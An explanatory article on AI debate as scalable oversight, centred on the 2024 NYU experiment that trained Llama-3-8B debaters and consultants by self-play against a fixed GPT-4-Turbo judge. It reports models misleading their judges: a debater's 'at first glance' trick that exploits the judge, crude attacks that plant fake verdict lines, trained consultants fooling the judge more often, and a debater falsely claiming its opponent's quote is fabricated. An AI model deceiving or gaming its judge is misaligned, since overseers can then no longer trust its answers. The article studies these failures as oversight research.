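# Training language models to win debates: the 2024 NYU self-play experiment

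## Debate as a way to supervise AI, and the experiments before the NYU training run

Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people supervising them. Two copies of a model argue for rival answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the arguments and picks a side. At New York University (NYU), Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small language model to win such debates against copies of itself. After this training, a language-model judge that could not read the text under debate answered questions about it about 4 percentage points more accurately. Training a single model to persuade the same judge produced no such gain. The effect of debate training is small, but it matters because debate was first proposed in 2018 as a training method,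 and in the following six years only one other team had tried to train debaters for this purpose.

Developers shape chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or rank a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Michael (2024), gives the example of someone asking for a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment. A rater who does not understand the subject cannot reliably reward the correct report over one that merely reads well, so training will favour whatever reads well. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor judge the work of a more capable or better informed AI system.

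### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two agents receive a question and each state an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so anything that raises one agent's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount.

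"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of objections instead of listing all the merits of each place, and each agent has an incentive to pick the most damaging objection.

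Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They hoped that, if this is true, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and that self-play could find that strategy. In self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs, a model trains against copies of itself. As one copy improves, the other faces a harder opponent and has to improve too.

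They supported this hope with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge H that can carry out only quick checks (formally, polynomial-time computations) can settle the class of questions known as P on its own. If one agent may give the judge a piece of evidence x about a question q, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x). These make up the class NP, whose answers are easy to check even when they are hard to find. If an opponent may then reply with any y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), and the first agent wins only if it has a statement that survives every possible reply. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the same judge can settle questions in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in any competitive game of polynomial length.

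Counting primes shows how this works. Alice says how many primes lie below a large number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half again, and so on, until the two disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. The theorem assumes optimal play and a judge who makes no mistake at the last step. Irving and colleagues said that neither assumption is guaranteed to hold with human judges, who may, for instance, believe what they want to hear.

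Their one quantitative experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a lying player took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the games. A search procedure with full access to the judge chose the moves, so neither player had learned to debate.

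In the proposal, debate supplies the training reward, and once training ends the model can answer questions without debating. Most later experiments instead had people or off-the-shelf models debate and measured how well the judge did. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* makes the same observation about the public literature as a whole. Irving and colleagues also let both agents choose what to argue for, so that neither had to lie, whereas later researchers usually assigned one debater the wrong answer, which guarantees a disagreement and makes the judge's accuracy easy to measure.

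### Short debates with human judges

In the first tests on long texts, debate did not help human judges. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, freelance writers wrote a short argument for the correct answer and another for a tempting wrong one, each with one to three quotations from the story. Then 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, with the quotations, or with both the quotations and the arguments.

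Quotations made judges more accurate, but adding arguments did not improve accuracy. On questions whose wrong option met both of the team's criteria for a good distractor, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey had come to mistrust the arguments and decided to ignore them.

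This was arguably hardly a debate, since neither writer answered the other. So in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of written counter-arguments, kept only the better half of a pool of 32 judges, and allowed five minutes per judgement. The judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time with quotations but no arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% with both arguments and counter-arguments. None of these differences was statistically significant.

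### Hiding the story from the judge

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, suspected that judges in earlier experiments could learn too much by skimming the story, so they hid it from the judge. In this version of the task, called hidden-passage QuALITY, the debaters read the whole story and the judge sees only the excerpts they quote, which the software confirms are genuine. The judge's lack of access to the story represents the gap between a human supervisor and a more capable AI, but only narrowly, because these debaters know more than the judge without necessarily reasoning any better.

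The team also made the debates more demanding. Nineteen people took part, twelve of them undergraduates from NYU's competitive debate team. The judge could question the debaters after each round and chose when to end the debate, so a debater who lied could not count on having the last word. Each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score.

For comparison, Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time, and the judge questions the expert without an opponent's help. They meant this as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a supervisor cannot verify the claims of an expert who may be dishonest. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) extends the comparison to ordinary use, where a person decides whether to accept a single model's answer. Consultancy is a harsh version of both situations, since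 a real assistant may well be right more than half the time.

Judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge never got a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive evidence, which an opposing debater would have supplied. The evidence for the ten-point gap is limited. The p-value was 0.04, from 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and the team added the consultancy condition partway through data collection, while the group of debaters was changing.

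When GPT-4 played the experts, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. When it did so as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with only 74% when it argued for the right answer.

Michael and colleagues read these four numbers as a trend. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled humans raised accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%. Two data points for each method are weak evidence of a trend, and accuracy in AI debate did not differ significantly from accuracy in human debate or human consultancy. But later experiments adopted a test based on the same idea.

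### Skill against accuracy, and the first attempt at training

The test measures the win rate of debaters of different ability, meaning how often each one gets the judge to favour its side. Each debater then argues against a copy of itself to measure judge accuracy, meaning how often the judge picks the correct answer. Win rate can be computed without knowing the correct answer, so developers could train on it even for questions that no human can settle. Such training raises the win rate. If judge accuracy also rises, the training is doing what Irving and colleagues hoped, but if accuracy falls, the training is producing better deceivers.

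Researchers often convert win rates into Elo ratings, as in chess. A debater rated E₁ should beat one rated E₂ with probability 1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)), so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan, at the AI company Anthropic, was the first to apply this test to models trained to debate. The debaters were versions of Claude 2, then Anthropic's current model, and they argued over hidden-passage QuALITY questions with two answers each. He used 1,586 questions for training and 500 for evaluation. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had ignored their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds, so Radhakrishnan used one-turn debates, in which each copy wrote a single long argument without seeing the other's.

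The reward came from the judge, another version of Claude 2. In each debate, the debater arguing for answer A received the judge's score (logit) for A minus its score for B, and the opponent received the negative of that number. Reinforcement learning then made arguments that earned high rewards more likely. A second reward, from a model of general human preferences, turned out to be unnecessary.

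In the main run, the researchers also trained the judge, using supervised learning to teach it to predict the correct answer from the question and the two arguments. They did this because, in earlier runs with a fixed judge, the debaters had picked up a stylistic trick of opening the case for a wrong answer by conceding that the right one might look correct "at first glance". This is a mild case of judge hacking, which means winning the judge's approval by exploiting its weaknesses instead of by giving correct answers or sound arguments. Training the judge alongside the debaters made the trick ineffective.

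The debaters got better at winning, by 100 Elo points according to Bowman's *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a set of slides covering the experiment. Judge accuracy on the held-out questions rose from 73.1% before training to 74.7% at step 25 and 77.7% at step 50. A "blind" judge, which saw the questions without any arguments, stayed at about 67% even after training on the same questions, so the judge had not simply learned to guess from the wording.

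The rise in judge accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7% measures what the judge learned from being shown correct answers, not the effect of better debaters. Each figure pools debates from debaters of every strength, and only the judge's checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from one point in its training) differs between them. Radhakrishnan also plotted accuracy against the debaters' Elo ratings and found no strong relationship for any of the judges.

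Bowman's slides present the run as a success because the whole system found the truth more often even as the dishonest debater grew more effective. Arnesen and colleagues count it as a failure to show that debate training raises judge accuracy. Both descriptions fit the data, but the second is the relevant one for the 2018 proposal. Researchers can't train a judge on correct answers that nobody knows, so the improvement would have to come from the debaters.

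### Stronger debaters without training

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) varied debaters' skill without training them. Their main method, best-of-N sampling, has a model write N versions of an argument and keeps the one that a second model, acting as the judge, rates most persuasive. This favors persuasive arguments, as training would, but leaves the debater's weights unchanged. The team used this method to build 20 debaters from four language models, with some also revising their arguments after criticism, and ran a tournament on hidden-passage QuALITY.

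In this experiment, judges did become more accurate as the debaters' ratings rose, and the advantage of arguing for the correct answer grew as debaters became more persuasive. With the strongest debaters, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%. With consultancy, model judges reached 54% and human judges 78%, and accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. Without help, model judges reached 48% and human judges 60%.

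The fall has to be interpreted carefully because the model judge was very agreeable. Arnesen and colleagues point out that it sided with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. A consultant is right in exactly half the sessions, so a judge that agrees 90% of the time can be correct at most 60% of the time, even if it rejects only wrong answers. Beyond a certain point, then, a more persuasive consultant necessarily lowers accuracy. Debate has no such ceiling, because one side is always right and the judge has to choose between them. Some of the gap between 76% and 54% therefore reflects the judge's agreeableness, although human judges showed a ten-point gap as well.

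A side experiment in the same work produced a result similar to those from 2022. Model judges were more accurate when they saw only the debaters' quotations than when they also saw their arguments, which gave the dishonest debater more opportunity to mislead them.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, tested whether these results held outside reading comprehension. The nine tasks included mathematics, logic, science questions and questions about images. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the debater, and the judges were mostly weaker models. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but this is limited evidence for debate because, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, a consultant who is wrong half the time is probably an easy baseline to beat.

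A harder test for debate is to compare it with the judge answering alone. In the reading tasks, where the judge could not see the text, debate helped all but the weakest judge. In the text tasks without a hidden passage, GPT-3.5 gained a little (p = 0.037) and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant gain. The weakest judge and the judge as strong as the debaters both did worse with a debate than without one. The link between debaters' skill and judges' accuracy was visible in the reading tasks but hard to make out in the others, and best-of-4 sampling raised a debater's rating without significantly raising accuracy. Kenton and colleagues called that a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method.

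They also let the model choose which side to argue, which is closer to how a developer would train one. In the reading tasks it chose the correct side 88% of the time, and judges were then more accurate overall with a lone consultant than with a debate, because agreeing with an expert who is usually right is a good policy. When the model had chosen the wrong side, judges were much more likely to notice in a debate. Those cases probably matter most for training, because a judge who approves a model's mistakes reinforces them.

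By the middle of 2024, the case for debate as a training method was therefore mostly indirect. Best-of-N sampling only approximates training, and a trained model can find strategies that never appear among sixteen samples. The one real training run had changed the judge and the debaters together and had found no clear benefit from debater skill. Nobody had run an experiment that trained debaters against a fixed judge, gave consultants comparable training, and ensured that the judge was not so agreeable that the consultants' results meant little. Michael and Rein, who had both worked on the human debates of 2023, set out to do this with Arnesen.

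## How the NYU team trained the judge, the debaters and the consultants

The NYU team first fine-tuned a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and then left it unchanged. Next they trained copies of a much smaller open model, Meta's Llama-3-8B, to persuade this judge, some as debaters and some as consultants. Because the judge stayed fixed, any change in its accuracy had to come from the speeches it read, unlike in Radhakrishnan's main run.

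### The debate protocol

Each debate is about one question on a QuALITY story, with two possible answers, one of them correct. For example, one question asks what the narrator of a science-fiction story wanted to ask his girlfriend, and one debater has to defend "To live with him for awhile" and the other "To marry him forever". As in the earlier hidden-passage experiments, only the debaters can read the story.

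A debate lasts two turns. In the first, each debater writes an opening speech without seeing the other's. In the second, each reads both openings and writes one more speech. The judge then picks one debater as the one defending the correct answer and gives a confidence between 50% and 100%. If it picks Debater A with 80% confidence, its confidence in B's answer is 20%. Unlike the judges in the human debates of 2023, this judge can't question the debaters or ask for more rounds, so nobody can answer a false claim made in a second speech.

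Debaters may quote the story. Software checks each quotation against the text and labels it as genuine or invalid, and the judge's instructions explain the labels. This stops debaters from passing off invented evidence as real, but they can still misread real evidence. In the story used for the girlfriend debate, the narrator has rehearsed a proposal that says he will need a wife "for at least a year or two". Both debaters quoted that line, one as proof that he wanted something temporary and the other as proof of a long-term commitment.

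### The judge

Michael calls this kind of design sandwiching. A non-expert judges with the help of a better-informed AI system, and researchers check whether the verdicts come close to those of an expert, here someone who has read the story. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, is a non-expert only in that it can't see the story, and it is far more capable than Llama-3-8B. The team chose it because weaker models, including GPT-3.5, made too many mistakes as judges in informal tests. No human judged the trained debaters, so the results concern what persuades and informs a language model.

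Without further training, GPT-4-Turbo had two faults as a judge. One was poor calibration. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the verdicts it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration matters because the debaters' reward is the judge's confidence. In the team's early tests, the probabilities the model assigned to the two debaters' names clustered near 0 and 1, which gives a debater little information about how much better one speech was than another.

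The judge's other fault was that it tended to agree with the consultant. As with Khan and colleagues' judge, this could have lowered accuracy in consultancy and biased the comparison in favour of debate.

To correct both faults, the team fine-tuned the model on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from earlier experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. The judge learned to predict each human judge's verdict and confidence. Roughly 10% of these verdicts may be wrong, but the team used them instead of the correct answers, which Radhakrishnan had used, because correct answers don't include a confidence level and the human verdicts produced a better-calibrated judge in early tests.

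The team used only the first speech from each of Khan and colleagues' consultancies, to cover more questions without letting GPT-4's speeches dominate the data. But the human judges had given the verdicts used as labels after the third speech, so the model judge was learning to predict opinions based partly on text it had not seen. The team defended this on the grounds that the finished judge was almost perfectly calibrated, and that Khan and colleagues had found three-round debates no easier to judge than one-round debates.

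The team tested an earlier version of the judge on one-turn debates between other models, which gives some idea of how much the fine-tuning helped. Accuracy rose from 69% before fine-tuning to 74% after, and the Brier score fell from 0.29 to 0.17. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the judge's probability and the truth (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better. A judge that always answered 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the original model's score.

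The team also tried some crude attacks on that earlier version. Opening and closing a speech with a sentence declaring the wrong answer correct raised the original model's error rate by 10 percentage points, as did ending a speech with a line in the format of the judge's own verdict. After fine-tuning, neither attack worked, and the judge no longer preferred the consultant. These results are reassuring about obvious attacks, but less so about the subtler ones a model might find when thousands of training examples reward it for persuading this particular judge.

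### Teaching a small model to debate by imitation

The debaters started from a version of Llama-3-8B with a lengthened context window, which can hold a whole story and the speeches. Before debate training, the model debated poorly. In the sample transcripts, it addresses "Ladies and gentlemen" and the "esteemed judge", announces what it will argue, quotes nothing from the story, and hits the length limit mid-sentence.

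Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example texts, fixed the worst of these problems. The team fine-tuned the debaters on 2,574 debate speeches and 1,716 examples of ordinary instruction-following. Of the speeches, 564 came from 97 of the debates that Michael and colleagues had collected, and 2,010 came from 335 debates by Khan and colleagues' strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 sampling. The team fine-tuned the consultants separately on 2,530 consultant speeches from the same two projects and 1,686 instruction examples.

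To save memory in the later preference training, the team froze the original weights and trained only low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights.

### Direct preference optimization

Imitation teaches a model what a debate speech looks like, but not which speeches win. To teach that, the team used a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more likely.

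The method comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. In the usual form of RLHF, developers first train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the ideal solution to this problem has a simple form. The ideal model gives a response y to a prompt x a probability proportional to

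π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π_ref is the starting model, r is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The same equation can be solved for the reward. Any trained model π then implies a reward of β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term is very expensive to compute, but it cancels out when two responses to the same prompt are compared. If preferences depend on the difference in reward, the model's implied probability that response y₀ is better than response y₁ is

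P_θ = σ(β [log(π(y₀|x)/π_ref(y₀|x)) − log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x))])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Standard DPO adjusts the model's weights to push this probability towards 1 whenever y₀ is the preferred response. It needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. In the NYU experiment, β was 0.5 and training started from the SFT model.

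### Branching rollouts

DPO needs pairs of speeches written in response to the same prompt, along with some way of telling which is better. The NYU team produced these pairs through self-play, using a procedure they call branching rollouts. In each debate they pick one side as the target, and the procedure then runs as follows:

1. The target writes two alternative opening speeches, and its opponent writes one. This gives two versions of the first turn, which share the opponent's opening.
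2. In each version, the target writes two alternative second speeches and the opponent again writes one. There are now four complete debates.
3. The judge reads all four and gives its confidence in the target's answer each time.
4. Each second speech receives the judge's confidence in the one debate that contains it. Each opening receives the average over the two debates that follow from it.

The procedure produces one pair of openings and two pairs of second speeches. The team ran it on 1,252 training questions, once with each side as the target, so each round of data collection yielded 1,252 × 2 × 3 = 7,512 pairs and required about 10,000 judge verdicts.

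This training doesn't use the correct answer. Both speeches in a pair defend the same answer, so the model can't earn a better score by switching to the correct one. It can only argue better for the answer it was given, which is wrong half the time. The training therefore also makes the model better at defending wrong answers, and judge accuracy will rise only if the improvement helps the honest side more.

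The opponent reads the target's opening before writing its second speech, so an opening with an easily exposed claim should get a lower average score. The opponent cannot reply to the target's second speech, because the debate is then over. The scores are noisy, since an opening's score is based on only two continuations and a second speech's score on a single verdict.

### How the team modified DPO

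Standard DPO uses only the order of the two speeches. If the judge's confidence is 0.70 after one and 0.69 after the other, it treats the first as better with complete certainty, just as it would if the numbers were 0.95 and 0.05. The NYU version replaces this certainty with a target preference:

P = σ(γC₀ − γC₁)

C₀ and C₁ are the scores of the two speeches, and γ controls how quickly a difference in score turns into a strong preference. The team used γ = 7 for debaters. Training minimises the cross-entropy between P and the model's implied preference P_θ, a measure of mismatch that is lowest when the two are equal.

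Suppose the judge's confidence is 0.70 and 0.60 in the two debates that follow from one opening, and 0.50 and 0.40 in the two that follow from the other. The openings then score 0.65 and 0.45.

| Pair of speeches | Scores | Target with γ = 7 | Target in standard DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two openings | 0.65 and 0.45 | σ(1.4) ≈ 0.80 | 1 |
| Second speeches after the better opening | 0.70 and 0.60 | σ(0.7) ≈ 0.67 | 1 |
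| Second speeches after the worse opening | 0.50 and 0.40 | σ(0.7) ≈ 0.67 | 1 |

The target also gives the training a stopping point. With β = 0.5, the model matches the 0.80 target once the ratio of the better opening's probability to the worse one's is about 16 times what it was in the SFT model. For the second speeches, the factor is about 4. Because these factors apply to whole speeches, the probability of each word needs to change only slightly. Standard DPO has no stopping point and keeps increasing this ratio for as long as training continues.

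Nvidia had published almost the same objective three months earlier, under the name reward-aware preference optimization. Its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) justifies the objective on the grounds that standard DPO makes the model "unlearn" rejected responses even when they are only slightly worse than the preferred ones. A later Nvidia paper, *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), showed that standard DPO is the special case in which the target gap in reward is infinite, which corresponds to an infinite γ in the NYU formula.

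To test whether the modification helped, the NYU team trained models for one round with standard DPO and with three ways of turning the judge's confidence into a reward: the confidence itself, its logarithm, and its log-odds. The models trained with these three rewards all won more often than the SFT model and the model trained with standard DPO. The team kept the plain confidence, which performed best overall. With this reward, only the difference between the scores matters, so 0.8 against 0.7 counts the same as 0.2 against 0.1. With log-odds, moving the judge from 0.90 to 0.99 would count for more than moving it from 0.50 to 0.90.

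The loss has another term, with a weight of 0.005, meant to raise the probability of the better speech. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two responses, which can widen while both become less likely. The Nemotron team saw this happen even when the preferred responses were good. *DPO-Shift* (2025) links the problem to preferred and rejected responses that are similar in meaning, as two speeches written by one model in defence of the same answer are likely to be. The usual remedy is to add ordinary SFT on the preferred response, and *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) shows mathematically that this pushes its probability up.

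Arnesen and colleagues print this term with the wrong sign. Their formula adds the better speech's probability to a loss that training minimises, which would make that speech less likely. This is probably a misprint, because they describe the term elsewhere as an SFT loss.

### Two rounds of training

The debaters went through two rounds of this training. In the first, the SFT model debated itself and the team trained it on the resulting 7,512 pairs. In the second, the newly trained model debated itself to produce another 7,512 pairs. The team then went back to the SFT model and trained it on all 15,024 pairs. The checkpoints they later evaluated all come from this last run.

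This is preference training on debates the model generated itself. In online reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model keeps producing new responses and learning from them as it changes. A common online method today is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). As *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes it, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

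The NYU debaters got fresh data only once after the initial batch. If a debater learned a new trick partway through the final run, the training data would include neither its opponent's replies to that trick nor the judge's scores for it. The experiment therefore tests the judge less severely than online training would, and it also gives the debaters less chance to learn to counter each other. It's hard to predict which of these matters more for judge accuracy.

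### Consultants and the three kinds of consultancy

The consultants went through the same stages: SFT, branching rollouts, and two rounds of modified DPO. A consultant writes two speeches for its assigned answer, and its reward is the judge's confidence in that answer after reading only those speeches. Before writing the second speech, it sees the first and an instruction to bring up new material.

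Consultant training also differed from debater training in using γ = 10, which makes the targets somewhat sharper. The team lowered the learning rate in the debaters' second round because this produced a stronger debater, but kept the original rate for consultants after finding that a lower one did not raise their win rate. They also gave the judge more warnings in consultancy, which, if anything, makes consultancy a harder baseline for debate to beat. They told the judge that the consultant would be wrong half the time, that it should trust only verified quotations, and that it should consider whether a consultant on the right side would have had stronger evidence.

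Comparing debate with a lone consultant still leaves a problem of interpretation. A judge in a debate hears the case for both answers, and this could help even if the debaters gained nothing from facing each other. The team therefore evaluated the consultants in three ways:

- In **single consultancy**, the judge reads one consultant's speeches for one answer and decides whether that answer is correct. This is the version from the earlier experiments, and the only one for which the team trained the consultants.
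- In **ensembled consultancy**, the judge assesses two single consultancies on the same question separately, one for each answer, and the team averages the results. If the judge gives answer A a confidence of 0.8 after hearing A's consultant, and answer B a confidence of 0.7 after hearing B's, then A ends up with the average of 0.8 and 0.3, which is 0.55, and wins narrowly.
- In **double consultancy**, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together in one transcript, as in a debate, although neither consultant has seen the other's.

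Ensembled and double consultancy use the same consultant model in different ways, with no additional training. Comparing their results separates the possible benefits of debate. If ensembled consultancy outperforms single consultancy, the judge benefits from having evidence for both answers. If double consultancy outperforms ensembled consultancy, the judge also benefits from comparing the two cases side by side.

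Any further advantage of debate over double consultancy must come from the debaters themselves. In a two-turn debate, they may benefit from reading each other's openings, from having trained to win when the judge can see an opposing case, or from both. To separate these effects, the team trained another set of debaters and consultants to give only one speech each. In a one-turn debate neither side sees the other's speech, so the format is identical to double consultancy, and the models differ only in what their training rewarded.

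## What the trained debaters and consultants did to judge accuracy

The NYU team tested the checkpoints on 433 questions from QuALITY's validation set. All came from the harder part of the dataset, and the wrong answer was always the one annotators had marked as the best distractor. Some of the 2023 human debates had used the same set, so the team removed any question whose story had appeared in the training transcripts.

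### Win rates and judge accuracy

To measure win rates, the team had every debater checkpoint debate every other one. Each pair debated each question twice, swapping sides, because some answers are easier to defend than others. The team converted the results into Elo ratings and used them to calculate each checkpoint's chance of beating an average opponent. That chance rose from 31% for the SFT model to 67% for the fully trained one, a gain of about 260 Elo points. Radhakrishnan's debaters gained 100 points. In direct matches, the trained model beat the SFT model 82.5% of the time.

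When each checkpoint debated a copy of itself, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the SFT debaters. The debaters' reward had not depended on which answer was correct.

Arnesen and colleagues give a p-value below 10⁻⁶ for this difference but don't name the test. It must have used more debates than a before-and-after comparison with one verdict per question, perhaps several per question or all the checkpoints together. Four points on 433 questions is about 17 extra correct verdicts. Even if no other verdicts changed, all 17 would go the same way by chance about once in 65,000 tries, far more often than once in a million. If the test treated repeated debates on the same question as independent, the p-value overstates how certain the result is.

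Consultants also became more persuasive, but the judge was no more accurate with the fully trained consultant than with the SFT one. The judge sided with the SFT consultant 36% of the time and with the fully trained one about half the time (Arnesen and colleagues give both 50% and 52%). The 36% may be low because every consultant in the judge's own training was either a human or GPT-4-Turbo.

Suppose accuracy was 68%, the average across all checkpoints, both before and after training. A judge that sides with the consultant 36% of the time must then accept about 54% of the correct answers and 18% of the wrong ones. When it sides with the consultant half the time, it must accept 68% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Training would have raised both acceptance rates by 14 percentage points, and a dishonest consultant would have fooled the judge almost twice as often.

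### Where debate's lead came from

The table gives judge accuracy averaged across checkpoints. The team had the SFT debater choose which answer to defend on each question, and counted the question as easy if it chose the correct answer and hard if it didn't. It chose correctly 66% of the time.

| Format | All questions | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
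| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The judge is nine percentage points more accurate with debate than with a single consultant, and most of that gain comes from hearing both sides. Averaging the judge's verdicts on two separate consultants, one for each answer, adds four points. Putting both consultants' speeches in one transcript adds another three, and replacing the consultants with debaters adds the last two. That last gain probably understates the benefit of fully trained debaters, because the averages include early checkpoints and accuracy rose during training only for debate.

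Nearly all of debate's advantage over double consultancy comes from the hard questions, where it leads by 3.7 points, compared with 0.3 on the easy ones. This is mildly encouraging, because supervisors most need help where the model tends to be wrong. But there are only about 150 hard questions, and the model that sorted them was trained to defend answers rather than choose them. Judge accuracy rose with debater skill on both hard and easy questions (p < 10⁻⁴ for each), which Arnesen and colleagues take as some evidence that debate might scale to stronger models.

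### What the models learned

The fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than the SFT debaters did. Training had the opposite effect on the consultants, who used 70% fewer quotations, though this trend was barely significant because the numbers varied so much. In the fully trained consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in the first, despite the instruction to bring up something new.

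Longer quotations are not always better evidence, although more quotation should help a judge that can't see the story. In the trained models' debate about what the narrator wanted to ask his girlfriend, one debater fills much of its last speech with a passage about the narrator kicking an elevator door. In preliminary work earlier in 2024, with different debaters, the team asked GPT-4-Turbo to use only the quotations in a speech to identify which answer it was defending. GPT-4-Turbo succeeded only 59–72% of the time, and the team considered the improvement from preference training too small to be important.

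Part of the gain may also come from the debaters learning not to repeat themselves. In the SFT models' version of the girlfriend debate, both second speeches repeat the same few sentences until they reach the length limit. The trained debaters fill that space with text from the story. This is an improvement, but a more capable model would not have had the problem before training.

The team also checked whether the models had learned to persuade only the judge they trained against. They used an untrained GPT-4o to judge the same checkpoints and compared the win rates with those from the trained GPT-4-Turbo judge. The correlation between the two was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. The lower figure suggests that much of what the consultants had learned didn't work on a different judge.

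The lower figure may have other causes. The consultants' win rates covered a narrower range than the debaters', and noise lowers a correlation more when the range is narrow. GPT-4o may also have tended to agree with whichever consultant it judged, as GPT-4-Turbo did before fine-tuning, when it agreed with consultants 72% of the time. The 0.98 correlation shows only that the debaters' persuasiveness carried over from one judge to the other. Both judges are OpenAI models, so a trick that exploited a weakness they share would also work on both.

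### Replies made no measurable difference

The NYU team found little sign that refutation, which the 2018 argument for debate relies on, affected the judge's verdicts. The judge was just as accurate with one-turn debates, where neither side could answer the other, as with two-turn debates. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. had also found that extra rounds did not help.

Arnesen and colleagues offer two possible explanations: either the debaters don't meaningfully refute each other, or they do but it doesn't help the judge. The girlfriend debate suggests that the first is at least part of the problem, because one of the trained debaters makes statements that look like rebuttals but don't refute anything. It says that its opponent's quotation is not in the story, then quotes the same sentence itself as the accurate version. In its opening speech, written before it had seen anything from its opponent,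 it twice adds a note that "Debater B's quote is not found in the text", each time after a genuine quotation of its own.

An 8-billion-parameter model may be too weak to refute well, in which case stronger debaters could still show the effect. The format also limits rebuttal, since each side can answer only once. Still, the 4-point gain is not evidence for the mechanism that Irving and colleagues proposed. They expected debate to keep working as models improve because each debater's skill at exposing errors would keep pace with its opponent's skill at hiding them. If the NYU gain came from debaters quoting more of the story, it gives little reason to expect this.

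### The same format with different training

The one-turn models also provide the cleanest test of the training objective. A one-turn debate looks the same to the judge as a one-turn double consultancy, but only the debaters had trained with a judge who also read an opposing speech.

At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with debaters and consultants. From the halfway point on, it was more accurate with every debater checkpoint than with any consultant checkpoint. These differences were statistically significant except in comparisons with the final consultant checkpoint. This exception matters because a developer would normally use the final checkpoint. The exception could be noise, or the consultants could have been starting to catch up.

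Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an opposing speech makes superficial tactics less rewarding. A bare assertion may persuade a judge that reads it alone, but it looks weak next to a speech full of verified quotations. The judge never compares a consultant's speech with an opposing one, so training can reward repetition or confident claims that work equally well for true and false answers, and learning these doesn't improve judge accuracy. The changes in quotation fit this explanation. It would also mean that debate training can help even if the debaters never answer each other, because the judge still compares their speeches.

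The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Besides the presence of an opposing speech, the debaters and consultants differed in the speeches they had imitated during SFT and in their preference training, which the team had tuned separately for each.

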